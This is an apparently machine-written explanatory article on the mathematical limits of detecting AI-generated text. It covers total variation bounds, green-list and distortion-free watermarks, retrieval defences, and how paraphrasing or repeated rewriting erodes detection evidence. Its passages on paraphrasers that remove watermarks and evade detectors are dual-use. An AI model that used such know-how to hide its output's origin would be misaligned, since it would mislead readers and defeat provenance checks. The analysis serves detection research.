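# Information-theoretic limits on detecting machine-generated content after transformation

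## What a detector can know and what a transformation does to it

Detecting AI-generated content means deciding from a text, image or recording whether an AI system produced it. Schools, publishers, platforms and regulators all have uses for detection, and in 2026 AI providers began building partial support for it into their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts a hidden statistical mark in the text of models launched after 2 August 2026, wherever it offers them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). OpenAI announced in the autumn that it would mark ChatGPT text in the European Union. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests show that editing can weaken the mark.

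People often paraphrase, translate, compress or crop machine-generated content, or pass it through a second model, before it reaches its audience. They sometimes do this to hide its origin, but often for ordinary reasons. Information-theoretic limits on detection describe how much evidence of that origin can remain after such a change. These limits apply even to a detector with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of the statistics of human and machine writing. Actual detectors can fall well short of them for unrelated reasons. The mathematics is short and mostly textbook material, but researchers disagree over which of its assumptions hold for real text, pictures and sound.

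### Scores, thresholds and errors

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) models a detector as a function that assigns a score to every possible text. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold and flags each text that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

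Suppose that 80% of machine texts and 30% of human texts contain some feature, such as a particular way of opening a paragraph, and that the two kinds of text are otherwise alike. A detector that flags the feature has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3.

Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. In the toy case, only the machine text has the feature with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the two texts tie with probability 0.38, so the AUROC is 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75.

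A single average of this sort can make a detector look better than it is, because it includes thresholds that nobody would use. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, argue for fixing a low FPR and reporting the TPR there. They use 1% and add that even this is probably too high in practice. At 1%, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Neither rate gives the probability that a flagged text is machine-generated, which also depends on how common machine text is among the texts checked. If one text in a hundred is machine-generated, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% is wrong on more than half of the texts it flags.

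### Total variation distance

How good can any detector get? The answer depends on how far apart the two sources lie. Write M for the probability distribution of machine texts and H for that of human texts. The total variation distance between them, TV(M, H), is the largest difference in probability that the two give to the same event:

TV(M, H) = max over events E of |M(E) − H(E)| = ½ Σₓ |M(x) − H(x)|

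The two expressions agree because the best event is the set of all texts x that are more likely under M than under H. TV ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no text in common. In the toy case, the best event is "the text has the feature", and TV is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The ceiling on detection follows in one step. At a given threshold the flagged texts form a single event. M gives that event the probability TPR and H gives it the probability FPR, and no event can separate the two by more than TV. Hence

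TPR ≤ FPR + TV(M, H)

for every detector and every threshold. Sadasivan and colleagues point out how demanding this is: catching 90% of machine texts while accusing only 1% of human authors requires a TV of at least 0.89. They also extend the inequality along the whole ROC curve to cap the AUROC. TV has a second reading, which Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Provenance*, prove in a few lines. If machine and human items are equally common, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is (1 − TV)/2, which comes to 25% in the toy case.

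Nobody can compute TV for real writing because there are far too many possible texts, and Sadasivan and colleagues concede that estimating it from a finite sample is extremely hard. TV also depends on what H and M cover. H may be everyone who writes English or one particular student, and M may be one model under one prompt or all the models on the market. A ceiling on detection for one choice of H and M need not hold for another.

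### Entropy and mutual information

Some texts leave almost no room for human and machine writing to differ. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". People and machines continue it in the same way because the first few words almost completely determine the rest. Entropy measures how uncertain such a choice is. For a choice with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measured in nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of about 0.69 nats, and a certain outcome has zero. For long texts, the useful measure is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next word given all the words before it. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) defines it as the limit of total entropy divided by length.

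Mutual information is how much learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. In the toy case, machine and human texts are equally common, so the uncertainty about a text's origin starts at 0.69 nats. Checking for the feature removes about 0.13 nats, and no detector can remove the rest.

### Three ways to detect

An unmarked detector uses no planted signal, so it has the advantage of needing no help from the company behind the model. It looks for existing differences between natural and AI-generated content, using either a classifier trained on examples of both or a statistical test. DetectGPT, an early statistical test, relies on the tendency of a language model to assign much higher probability to its own output than to slightly altered versions of it. Tewari describes all unmarked detection as a hypothesis test of "this came from the natural distribution" against "this came from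 the AI distribution", and notes that nothing stops the second distribution from moving arbitrarily close to the first.

Watermarks need the provider's help, so *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) classes them as "prepared" methods. The provider changes how the model generates text so that the output carries a signal that a detector with a secret key can test for. In the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the signal is a bias towards certain tokens. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each choice it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The scheme uses the previous token and the key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" share γ and a "red" remainder. It then adds a constant δ to the scores of the green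 tokens, and the model chooses as usual. With δ = 2, the probability of each green token rises by a factor of about 7.4 relative to the red ones. If green and red tokens were equally likely before, the model now picks a green one 88% of the time. If a single red token had a probability of 99.9%, the model still picks it more than 99% of the time, so the scheme rarely changes a word that the context dictates.

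To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model. Someone who writes without knowledge of the lists should hit green about γT times in T tokens. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count G exceeds that expectation:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In one of the paper's examples, γ is 0.25 and the text has 36 tokens, so 9 would be expected to be green by chance. The text has 28, which gives a z of about 7.3, and the probability of this happening by chance is below one in a trillion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging at z > 4, where the formula gives a false positive rate of about 3 texts per 100,000. The true rate is somewhat higher, partly because a phrase that recurs in a text gets the same colour each time, so its repetitions are not independent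 evidence. They recommend counting it only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that the formula underestimates false positives when every green list has exactly the same size, whereas an exact binomial test is valid if the scheme colours each token independently. In the 2023 experiments, 98.4% of 200-token outputs passed the threshold, and the misses came mostly from low-entropy text.

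The green list shifts the model's word frequencies. A distortion-free watermark leaves them unchanged, averaged over all possible keys, and puts its signal in the randomness used to choose words. Anthropic explains its own mark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, by comparing it to a game whose random moves come from the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice nothing, but someone who knows pi can check the list of moves against its digits. The TV between marked and unmarked output of a distortion-free scheme can be zero for a single text without the key and close to 1 with it.

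The third approach is to keep records of what the model generates. In the design of Krishna and colleagues, the provider stores every output. When someone submits a text, the provider compares its meaning with the meanings of the stored outputs and reports any match above a threshold. As Krishna and colleagues stress, the AUROC ceiling of Sadasivan and colleagues does not apply here, because a match does not depend on whether the text looks human.

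### Transformations as channels

Paraphrasing, compression and cropping are all channels, the information-theoretic term for any process that turns an input into an output, perhaps with some randomness. A channel is defined by its probabilities K(y | x), the chance that input x comes out as y. A crop sends each image to one result with certainty, while a paraphraser can produce many different wordings, each with its own probability. Several transformations in a row also form a channel.

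Write KM for the distribution of machine texts after the channel and KH for that of human texts after the same channel. The data processing inequality states that

TV(KM, KH) ≤ TV(M, H)

In words, no processing can make two sources easier to tell apart if both pass through it. The proof needs two facts, that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and that the probabilities K(y | x) add up to 1 over all outputs y:

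2 TV(KM, KH) = Σ_y |Σₓ K(y | x)(M(x) − H(x))|
≤ Σ_y Σₓ K(y | x) |M(x) − H(x)|
= Σₓ |M(x) − H(x)| = 2 TV(M, H)

Anyone with the original text could apply the transformation to it and then run the best detector for transformed text. So no detector can do better after the transformation than the best detector could before it. Likewise, the transformation cannot increase the mutual information between a text and its origin.

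Equality holds for any reversible channel, such as lossless compression. Other channels can remove all the evidence. Gao and colleagues imagine human programmers and a language model that each choose between a program for an all-black video and one for an all-white video. The humans choose black three quarters of the time, and the model chooses it one quarter of the time. The TV between the human and model distributions is 0.5, but a renderer that turned both programs into the same clip would leave nothing to detect. Gao and colleagues add that the theorem concerns the best possible detector. A particular detector may well improve when someone resizes or cleans its input first, because this makes existing evidence easier for it to use.

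The theorem applies only when both classes go through the same channel, a condition easily overlooked in discussions of paraphrasing. A platform that recompresses every upload meets this condition. A student who runs a chatbot's essay through a paraphraser does not, because classmates submit their own essays unaltered. The detector then has to separate paraphrased machine text (KM) from unaltered human text (H), which the theorem does not cover. Paraphrasing may reduce the distance between the two classes, or increase it by adding patterns of its own.

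In the toy case, suppose a rewriter keeps the feature's value (present or absent) 60% of the time and otherwise redraws it with a fair coin. A feature that appears at rate p before rewriting appears at rate 0.6p + 0.2 afterwards. If everyone's text is rewritten, the machine rate falls from 80% to 68% and the human rate rises from 30% to 38%, so TV drops from 0.5 to 0.3. A second pass reduces it to 0.18, and further passes take it towards zero. The mutual information falls from 0.13 nats to 0.05 after one pass and 0.02 after two.

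If only machine text goes through the rewriter, the human rate stays at 30%. TV falls to 0.38 after one pass and 0.308 after two, then levels off at 0.2 because the machine rate settles at the coin's 50%. If the rewriter instead inserts the feature 95% of the time when it redraws, one pass raises the machine rate to 86% and TV to 0.56, making the text easier to detect than it was before rewriting.

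| Passes through the rewriter | Both classes, fair coin | Machine text only, fair coin | Machine text only, 95% rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.308 | 0.596 |
| Many | 0 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

In general, the distance that matters, TV(KM, H), is at most TV(KM, KH) + TV(KH, H). The first term is the original difference after both distributions pass through the channel, which cannot increase it. The second is how much the rewriter would change human writing. For one pass of the fair-coin rewriter the terms are 0.30 and 0.08, and for the 95% rewriter they are 0.30 and 0.26. A rewriter that leaves the statistics of human text unchanged makes the second term zero and restores the guarantee. A rewriter can also overshoot. If its own rate is 10%, the feature ends up less common in machine text than in human text, and a detector that still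 treats it as a sign of a machine does worse than guessing.

Watermarks are less sensitive to the condition because their evidence is a dependence between the text and the key. Human writing has no such dependence, and a rewriter without the key cannot create one. The false-positive rate therefore stays roughly where the designer set it, whichever texts are rewritten, and the mutual information between text and key can only fall. The exception is a rewriter that uses the key itself. Krishna and colleagues note that a paraphraser used to remove a watermark must be a different model from the watermarked one, since otherwise the paraphrase is watermarked too.

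### Written by a machine, touched by a machine, or marked

That exception now comes up in ordinary office work. Axios describes a communications team that drafts a press release itself and asks Claude to tidy, translate or format it. The finished document could carry the mark. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that the mark can flag text the model only proofread, which the European Union's AI Act exempts from marking, while an article written entirely by AI can appear without a label.

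Three questions get mixed up in such cases: whether a machine wrote the text, whether a machine processed it at some point, and whether it carries a particular provider's watermark. For the press release, the answers are no, yes and probably yes. For an article that Claude wrote and a model without a watermark then reworded, they are yes, yes and perhaps no. A detector that doesn't use a watermark tries to answer the first question, but it only measures how closely the text resembles one group of texts or another. A watermark test directly answers only the third. Gao and colleagues make the same point about video. A rendering service can add its watermark to an animation whose code a person wrote, and the watermark is then good evidence that the service processed the file but no evidence about the author.

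A negative result is even less informative. Southern (2026) explains in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that finding no watermark does not mean a text is free of AI. The text may come from a model that adds no watermark, or editing may have removed the watermark. Most readers cannot run the test, because Anthropic offers its detector only to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers and similar bodies, and to selected companies that need to check their own output.

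Outsiders without the key can still test whether a given model watermarks its output at all. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried this on Claude using only prompts and responses. The published test, which looks for word preferences that shift with the preceding text, found no shift in ten configurations on a model that Anthropic states is marked. Experiments on a small open model showed one way a test can miss an active watermark. SynthID-Text does not mark a word whose preceding context has already occurred, so if an implementation counts the prompt as part of that history, the test measures only words that the scheme leaves unmarked. A redesigned test found a shift on the marked model and none on two sibling models then considered unmarked. Desyatirikov still classed the result as inconclusive because the model had refused many of the requests, and some contexts more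 often than others. After Anthropic later listed the siblings as marked too, one of them now showed a shift of the same size.

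## The view that detection fades as machine text approaches human text

Without a watermark, a detector depends entirely on differences between machine and human writing. Language models learn by imitating human text, so those differences might shrink as models improve, which would make detection harder. Sadasivan and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 paper, which they revised in January 2025. They also argue that a paraphraser can have the same effect without better models, by moving finished machine text closer to human text.

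A forerunner of their result appears in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020). It treats tokens as independent draws and considers the best detector that flags no more than a fixed share of human texts. In a text of n tokens, the share of machine texts that this detector misses falls roughly as

exp(−n(c − h))

Here h is the entropy of human writing per token, and c, the cross-entropy, is the model's average surprisal per token on human text. Their difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the model matches human writing exactly. Training lowers c but doesn't change h, so a better language model is harder to detect. At 200 tokens, the formula gives a miss rate of about 0.005% for a gap of 0.05 nats per token and about 14% for a gap of 0.01 nats per token.

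### A ceiling on the whole curve

The inequality TPR ≤ FPR + TV limits a detector at a single threshold. Sadasivan and colleagues apply it at every threshold to cap the AUROC. Write x for the false-positive rate and t for TV. The true-positive rate cannot exceed x + t, and no rate can exceed 1, so

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(x + t, 1) dx
= ∫ from 0 to 1−t of (x + t) dx + ∫ from 1−t to 1 of 1 dx
= (1 − t)²/2 + t(1 − t) + t
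= 1/2 + t − t²/2

On a plot, this ceiling starts at height t, rises at 45 degrees and flattens when it reaches 1. The region above it is a triangle in the top left corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 1 − t, and no detector's curve can enter it. At t = 0 the triangle covers half the square, and no detector can do better than guessing.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Lowest error rate, both classes equally common |
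|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 6% | 47.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

Even at a total variation distance that allows an AUROC of 0.875, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human authors misses about half of machine texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound is possible using TV alone. For any human distribution that gives some texts zero probability, they construct a machine that meets the bound exactly. With t = 0.2, 20% of the machine's output consists of texts that no human would write. The machine never produces the most common texts that together make up 20% of human writing, and it matches human frequencies on everything else. A detector that scores each text by its rarity among humans then reaches the bound at every threshold.

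Most pairs of distributions allow less than this. In the toy case, where 80% of machine texts and 30% of human texts share a feature, the TV is 0.5 but the best possible AUROC is 0.75. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best detector catches only 2.7% of machine texts, because the feature is only 2.7 times as common in them as in human texts. So a low TV rules out a good detector, but a fairly high TV does not guarantee one that is useful at low false-positive rates.

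Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, stresses that the ceiling on detection applies to a particular observation. A longer text, or several texts from one source, has its own total variation distance, and the main reply to Sadasivan and colleagues starts from that fact.

### Watermarks and pseudorandom words

The theorem holds for any two distributions, so Sadasivan and colleagues can apply it to a watermarked passage s that someone has paraphrased. They compare the rewordings that the paraphraser produces with the wordings that people would choose for the same content. For any watermark test,

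P(test flags the paraphrase) ≤ P(test flags a human wording) + TV(paraphrases of s, human wordings of s)

If a paraphraser's distribution of wordings is within 0.1 of the human distribution in total variation distance, a watermark test that flags 1% of human wordings can flag at most 11% of the paraphrases. So if a paraphraser writes like a particular group of people, the test will either miss many of its paraphrases or falsely flag many of that group's texts.

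The inequality is sound, but it rules out reliable detection only when the TV is small. A paraphraser that keeps half of the original word choices may keep much of the watermark, and those same choices put its output far from what people write when they express the same content afresh. The corollary does not establish whether any real paraphraser gets close enough to human writing.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a different objection, based on how language models choose words. The software expands a short seed into a long stream of numbers that look random, and those numbers determine each choice. For a given prompt and a seed of b bits, the model can produce at most 2^b texts, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of them. Strictly speaking, TV is then almost 1, so the theorem does not limit detection.

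Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a detector could exploit this only by working out whether some seed produces the text. If the pseudorandom generator is cryptographically strong, no polynomial-time program can do so with more than a negligible advantage. They define a computational version of TV that counts only events an efficient program can test, and prove that it exceeds the TV for truly random sampling by at most a tiny term ε. The AUROC ceiling therefore holds for every efficient detector once ε is added. This version of the limit depends on bounded computing power as well as on statistics. A distortion-free watermark avoids it because its key lets the detector reconstruct the randomness.

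### Whether the distance shrinks

The theorem gives a ceiling on detection for any value of TV, but it doesn't determine that value. Sadasivan and colleagues used two experiments to show that better models come closer to human text. In one, they trained LSTMs, an older type of neural network for sequences, on artificial data with known probabilities, so they could compute TV exactly. TV fell as the networks grew, for every vocabulary size and sequence length they tried.

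The other experiment compared WebText, a collection of text from the web, with the output of the four sizes of GPT-2, a model family that OpenAI released in 2019. To make TV possible to estimate, the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups of roughly equal size and replaced each token with the label of its group. Six tokens then have 15,625 possible combinations instead of more than 10²⁸. At every sequence length, the estimated TV, averaged over 30 runs, fell as model size increased.

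This measure is crude. Replacing tokens with group labels is itself a channel, so by the data processing inequality, the distance between label sequences cannot exceed the distance between the texts. A model could swap every word for another in the same group without changing the result. The experiment therefore estimates only a lower bound on TV, and a decrease in that bound does not show that TV itself decreased.

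Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, argues that training itself makes machine text converge on human text. Training minimises the KL divergence between human text and the model, and by Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), TV goes to zero as the divergence does. The inequality is correct, but its KL divergence covers the whole text and generally grows with length. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.2 on a 300-token text, the divergence must be at most 0.08 nats, which is less than 0.0003 nats per token. A gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then gives TV ≤ 1.22, which is uninformative because TV cannot exceed 1. Ganie also proposes a trade-off between certainty about style and certainty about content, but bases it on an analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which adds no evidence.

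The models that people use have also moved away from human text. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then post-train it to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base and post-trained models continue the same human-written openings. By several measures of overlap with human text, and across subject areas, human continuations came closest, followed by base models and then post-trained models. The more accurate detectors also flagged post-trained output far more often than base output. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram, which often rated base-model text as overwhelmingly human but not text from the instruction-tuned versions.

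A detector's failure is weak evidence that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is small, so it does not show that base models have almost closed the gap. Garland (2026) explains why in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. When human and machine text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, so a classifier with accuracy a proves that TV is at least 2a − 1. A poor classifier may have missed differences that a better one would find.

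*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes such a better classifier, DivEye. Trained on human text and on output from eight variants of a model, it reached 97.33% accuracy on held-out text from the base model and 100% on variants with some kinds of post-training. If the test classes were balanced, 97.33% accuracy implies a TV of about 0.95 or more for the base model's text. The dataset had only 600 texts, and the detector had seen the same models in training, so the figure could be off by several points and may not carry over to other material. Even so, it suggests that the ceiling on detecting untouched text is well above the performance of the detectors that base models fool.

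The distance between machine and human text is not necessarily permanent. Post-training reflects what developers want from an assistant, and Sadasivan and colleagues note that an adversary could train a model to mimic a chosen group of people. Whether detection fades therefore depends partly on developers' aims and partly on how capable their models become.

### Whose writing counts as human

The best achievable detection performance can also be low even if models do not improve. Schnell points out that human prose has no single distribution, because a mathematician proving a lemma, a child in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language are different sources. A university that receives an essay does not know how that student writes, so the same detector must work for all students.

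Garland turns this into a bound. If a student's writing lies within δ of the machine's, any detector's false-positive rate for that student is at least TPR − δ, because TPR − FPR can't exceed δ. If the university requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student, and the nearest student is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays. If 10% of students lie within 0.05 and the detector catches 80% of machine essays, the average false-positive rate is at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%, or 750 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays.

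Garland presents these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured the quantities behind them. A distance of 0.05 for an individual seems to overstate the overlap. One student's writing covers a much narrower range than everything a model might write for the same task, so the distance can be close to 1 even if the style is bland. Pooling many students hides this, and Garland notes in an appendix that a small distance for a group does not mean that its members are individually close. To support small values, Garland also cites TV estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for GPT-3 from Sadasivan and colleagues, but the estimates in the 2025 version of their paper are for LSTMs and GPT-2.

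A bound for groups is more useful than one for individuals, because an assessor who does not know the student cannot use that student's writing habits. The average false-positive rate in a group is at least TPR − TV(group, machine). If second-language writers as a group had a total variation distance of 0.6 from machine text, a detector that catches 80% of machine essays would wrongly flag at least 20% of their essays.

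Garland takes the record of early detectors as a sign of such overlap. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% on average. But Schnell compares this with a later study by Yang Jiang and colleagues, whose detectors for Graduate Record Examination essays separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers. So for that exam and that model, TV must have been large, and overlap did not make false accusations unavoidable. The bound for groups still holds, but the size of its effect has to be measured for each kind of task.

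### Rewriting as a random walk

With a rewriter, the question becomes how far repeated editing can move a finished text, rather than how closely a model imitates people. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed mathematical treatment of this idea. It fixes a prompt and the ideas that an answer must express. The answer has n sentences in a fixed order, each with a finite list of allowed phrasings. Every combination of phrasings counts as an admissible text, provided that all the combinations preserve the meaning and reach a minimum quality.

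These texts form the points of a graph, and a line joins two texts if they differ in exactly one sentence. An answer with two sentences, one with two allowed phrasings and the other with three, gives a graph of six texts. Rewriting is a random walk on the graph, and each attempt has three steps:

1. The walk picks one of the n sentences at random.
2. It draws a new phrasing for that sentence. A scoring language model assigns a probability q to each complete text that could result, and the walk draws in proportion to q^β.
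3. It accepts the change with some probability, which must be the same for a move and its reverse. Otherwise the text stays as it was, though the attempt still counts.

β controls how strongly the walk is biased toward text with high probability under the scoring model. At β = 0 all phrasings have equal weight, at β = 1 the walk follows the model's probabilities, and larger values shift it toward the most predictable wording.

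After many attempts, the walk settles into a stationary distribution, in which each text's frequency is proportional to q^β. At these frequencies, the flow between any two neighbours is equal in both directions, so further rewriting leaves the distribution unchanged. The acceptance rule affects how quickly the walk reaches this distribution, but not the distribution itself. The original machine text does not affect the distribution either, as long as accepted moves connect all the admissible texts.

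The speed depends on the spectral gap γ, which is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the walk's transition matrix. A large gap means that the walk moves freely among the texts, and a small one means that bottlenecks hold it back. Ponde and colleagues use a standard theorem on random walks to show that after k attempts

TV(rewritten text, stationary distribution) ≤ ½ √(1/p − 1) · e^(−γk)

where p is the stationary probability of the least likely text. The distance shrinks geometrically, but the constant in front can be enormous. For 20 sentences with three equally likely phrasings each, it is about 29,500.

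Ponde and colleagues give a much sharper bound for an idealised case in which the choice of phrasing for one sentence does not affect the others. The walk has forgotten the original once it has accepted a new phrasing for every sentence. If it accepts each proposed change with probability τ, a given sentence has had no accepted rewrite after k attempts with probability (1 − τ/n)^k, which is at most e^(−τk/n). Adding up over the n sentences gives

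TV ≤ n · e^(−τk/n)

For a text of 20 sentences in which the walk accepts half of the proposed rewrites, TV after k attempts is at most 20 · e^(−k/40). Bringing this bound down to 0.05 takes k ≥ 40 × ln 400, or about 240 attempts. About 120 of those succeed, an average of six per sentence. So many are needed because the walk picks sentences at random and rewrites some repeatedly before it reaches others. The bound exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, until about 120 attempts. After that, every 28 or so further attempts halve it. A text of 40 sentences needs about 535 attempts for the same guarantee.

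Sentences in real prose constrain one another. Ponde and colleagues extend the bound to cases where the total effect of changing one sentence on the choices for the others, α, is less than 1. The walk then needs 1/(1 − α) times as many attempts. With α = 0.5, the 20-sentence text needs about 480 attempts, and as α approaches 1 the guarantee disappears.

So far, the argument shows only that the walk's distribution stops depending on the starting text. To show that the walk approaches human writing, Ponde and colleagues assume that for every prompt, the human distribution over admissible texts is the stationary distribution at one shared value of β. They estimate β from m human texts by finding the value that makes each human sentence most likely, given the rest of its text. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so four times as many texts halve it. The texts can come from other prompts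 because the same β applies to every prompt. The total distance from human writing is then at most the sum of the errors from too few rewrites and too few human texts. If that total were 0.05, the theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues would limit any detector to an AUROC of 0.55 on a single text.

### What the convergence theorem takes for granted

This result depends mostly on the shared setting, and Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that training the scoring model on human text does not guarantee it. If one adjustment to a language model reproduced human phrasing for every prompt, that model would already imitate human writing almost perfectly, and the hard part of the problem would be solved before any rewriting.

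Tuning β alone can also do little to correct the model's mistakes. Suppose that each of 20 sentences has two phrasings to which the scoring model assigns equal probability, but people choose the first 90% of the time. Every value of β gives the two phrasings equal frequencies. The theorem still holds and the walk converges, but a detector that flags any text with fewer than 15 first phrasings catches about 98% of the rewritten texts and wrongly flags about 1% of human ones. TV between the rewritten and human texts stays at about 0.97 however long the rewriting continues.

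In the bound TV(KM, KH) + TV(KH, H) from the previous section, K can stand for the whole sequence of rewrites. Repeated rewriting drives the first term to zero because machine and human originals converge to the same distribution. The second term also goes to zero only if that distribution matches human text. Rewriting can therefore erase every trace of which model wrote the original while leaving clear traces of the rewriter. Experiments are needed to determine whether real rewriters drift towards human writing or towards a style of their own.

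Ponde and colleagues also prove a version without the shared setting, in which the rewriter learns its rule directly from human answers to the same prompt. The candidate rules must include one that leaves human writing exactly unchanged. The guarantee requires a number of human answers that grows in proportion to the number of admissible texts. With 20 sentences and three phrasings of each, there are about 3.5 billion admissible texts, and the bound requires more than three trillion human answers for a sampling error of 0.05. That number is sufficient, and a better method might need far fewer, but it shows how much the earlier result relied on the shared setting.

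The walk on the graph never splits, merges or reorders sentences and never changes the ideas, so it compares a machine's answer only with human answers that follow the same plan. If people tend to organise their answers differently or make different points, a detector can still use that difference after any number of one-sentence rewrites. Every combination of phrasings also has to work as a complete text, and a pronoun that depends on a name in the previous sentence is enough to break this condition.

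Ponde and colleagues report no experiments. They do not give a spectral gap for an actual paraphraser or estimate β from human essays, so the figure of 240 attempts applies to an idealised text whose sentences do not interact.

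## The view that enough text always reveals a difference

A rewriter that brings machine text close to human text leaves little evidence in any one text, but a detector may have many texts from the same source. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot, where an investigator can read all of the account's posts instead of just one. They argue that if machine and human writing differ at all, enough samples will reveal the difference.

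### A vote over samples

Suppose a source produces n independent samples, all written by a machine or all written by people. Let δ be the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human writing for one sample. By the definition of TV, some event A, such as "the sample contains this feature", has probability p for human samples and p + δ for machine samples. A detector counts the samples that fall in A and attributes the source to a machine if their share exceeds the midpoint, p + δ/2.

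This vote goes wrong only if the share lands at least δ/2 away from its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent draws strays, limits the probability of that to exp(−2n(δ/2)²), which is exp(−nδ²/2). The vote's true-positive rate is therefore at least 1 − exp(−nδ²/2), and its false-positive rate is at most exp(−nδ²/2). No test can separate two distributions by more than their TV, so

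TV(Mⁿ, Hⁿ) ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2)

where Mⁿ and Hⁿ are the distributions of n independent machine samples and n independent human samples. The distance tends to 1 exponentially fast for any δ above zero.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.9 gives n = 2 ln 20/δ², or about 6/δ². For δ = 0.1, that is about 600 samples. If the two kinds of source are equally common, the best detector errs 45% of the time with one sample and at most 5% of the time with 600. Low false-positive rates require surprisingly few extra samples. With a suitably placed threshold, about 670 samples guarantee that the vote catches 90% of machine sources and wrongly flags at most 1% of human ones. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% takes about 1,040.

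### The best detector and its price

The vote gives every sample in A the same weight. The best detector uses the exact probabilities and attributes the source to a machine if

M(s₁) × M(s₂) × … × M(sₙ) ≥ H(s₁) × H(s₂) × … × H(sₙ)

This is a likelihood-ratio test. It flags the event whose probabilities under Mⁿ and Hⁿ differ most, so no detector has a larger gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates.

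In the toy case, where 80% of machine texts and 30% of human texts have a feature, each text with the feature adds ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 to the evidence for a machine, and each text without it subtracts 1.25. Given ten texts from one source, the detector flags the source if at least six have the feature. It catches 96.7% of machine sources and wrongly flags 4.7% of human ones. The difference between these rates is the total variation distance (TV), which is 0.92 for ten texts and 0.5 for one.

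Chakraborty and colleagues turn the vote into a sample-complexity theorem. To reach an AUROC of ε, the best detector needs a number of samples of the order

n ≈ (1/δ²) · ln(1/(1 − ε))

They present this as the number of samples that detection requires, but their proof shows only that about this many are enough. The proof also assumes that the likelihood-ratio test reaches the AUROC ceiling of Sadasivan and colleagues, which it generally does at only one threshold. A safe calculation uses the lower bound (1 + TV)/2 on the best AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.99 at δ = 0.1, it gives 921 samples, while the original proof gives 530. The correction at most doubles the number, so the theorem is still right about how the number depends on δ.

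Sometimes far fewer samples are enough. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, define sample complexity as the smallest n at which TV reaches 0.9. Up to a constant factor, it equals 1 divided by the Hellinger divergence, Σ(√M(x) − √H(x))², which lies between δ² and 2δ. The number of samples needed is therefore between the order of 1/δ and 1/δ². It is near the top of that range if the feature is common in both kinds of writing and near the bottom if only machines produce it.

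| Gap δ per sample | Enough for any pair of sources (vote) | Needed if about half of both classes have the feature | Needed if only machines produce the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 270 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 1,080 | 45 |
| 0.025 | 9,600 | 4,330 | 91 |

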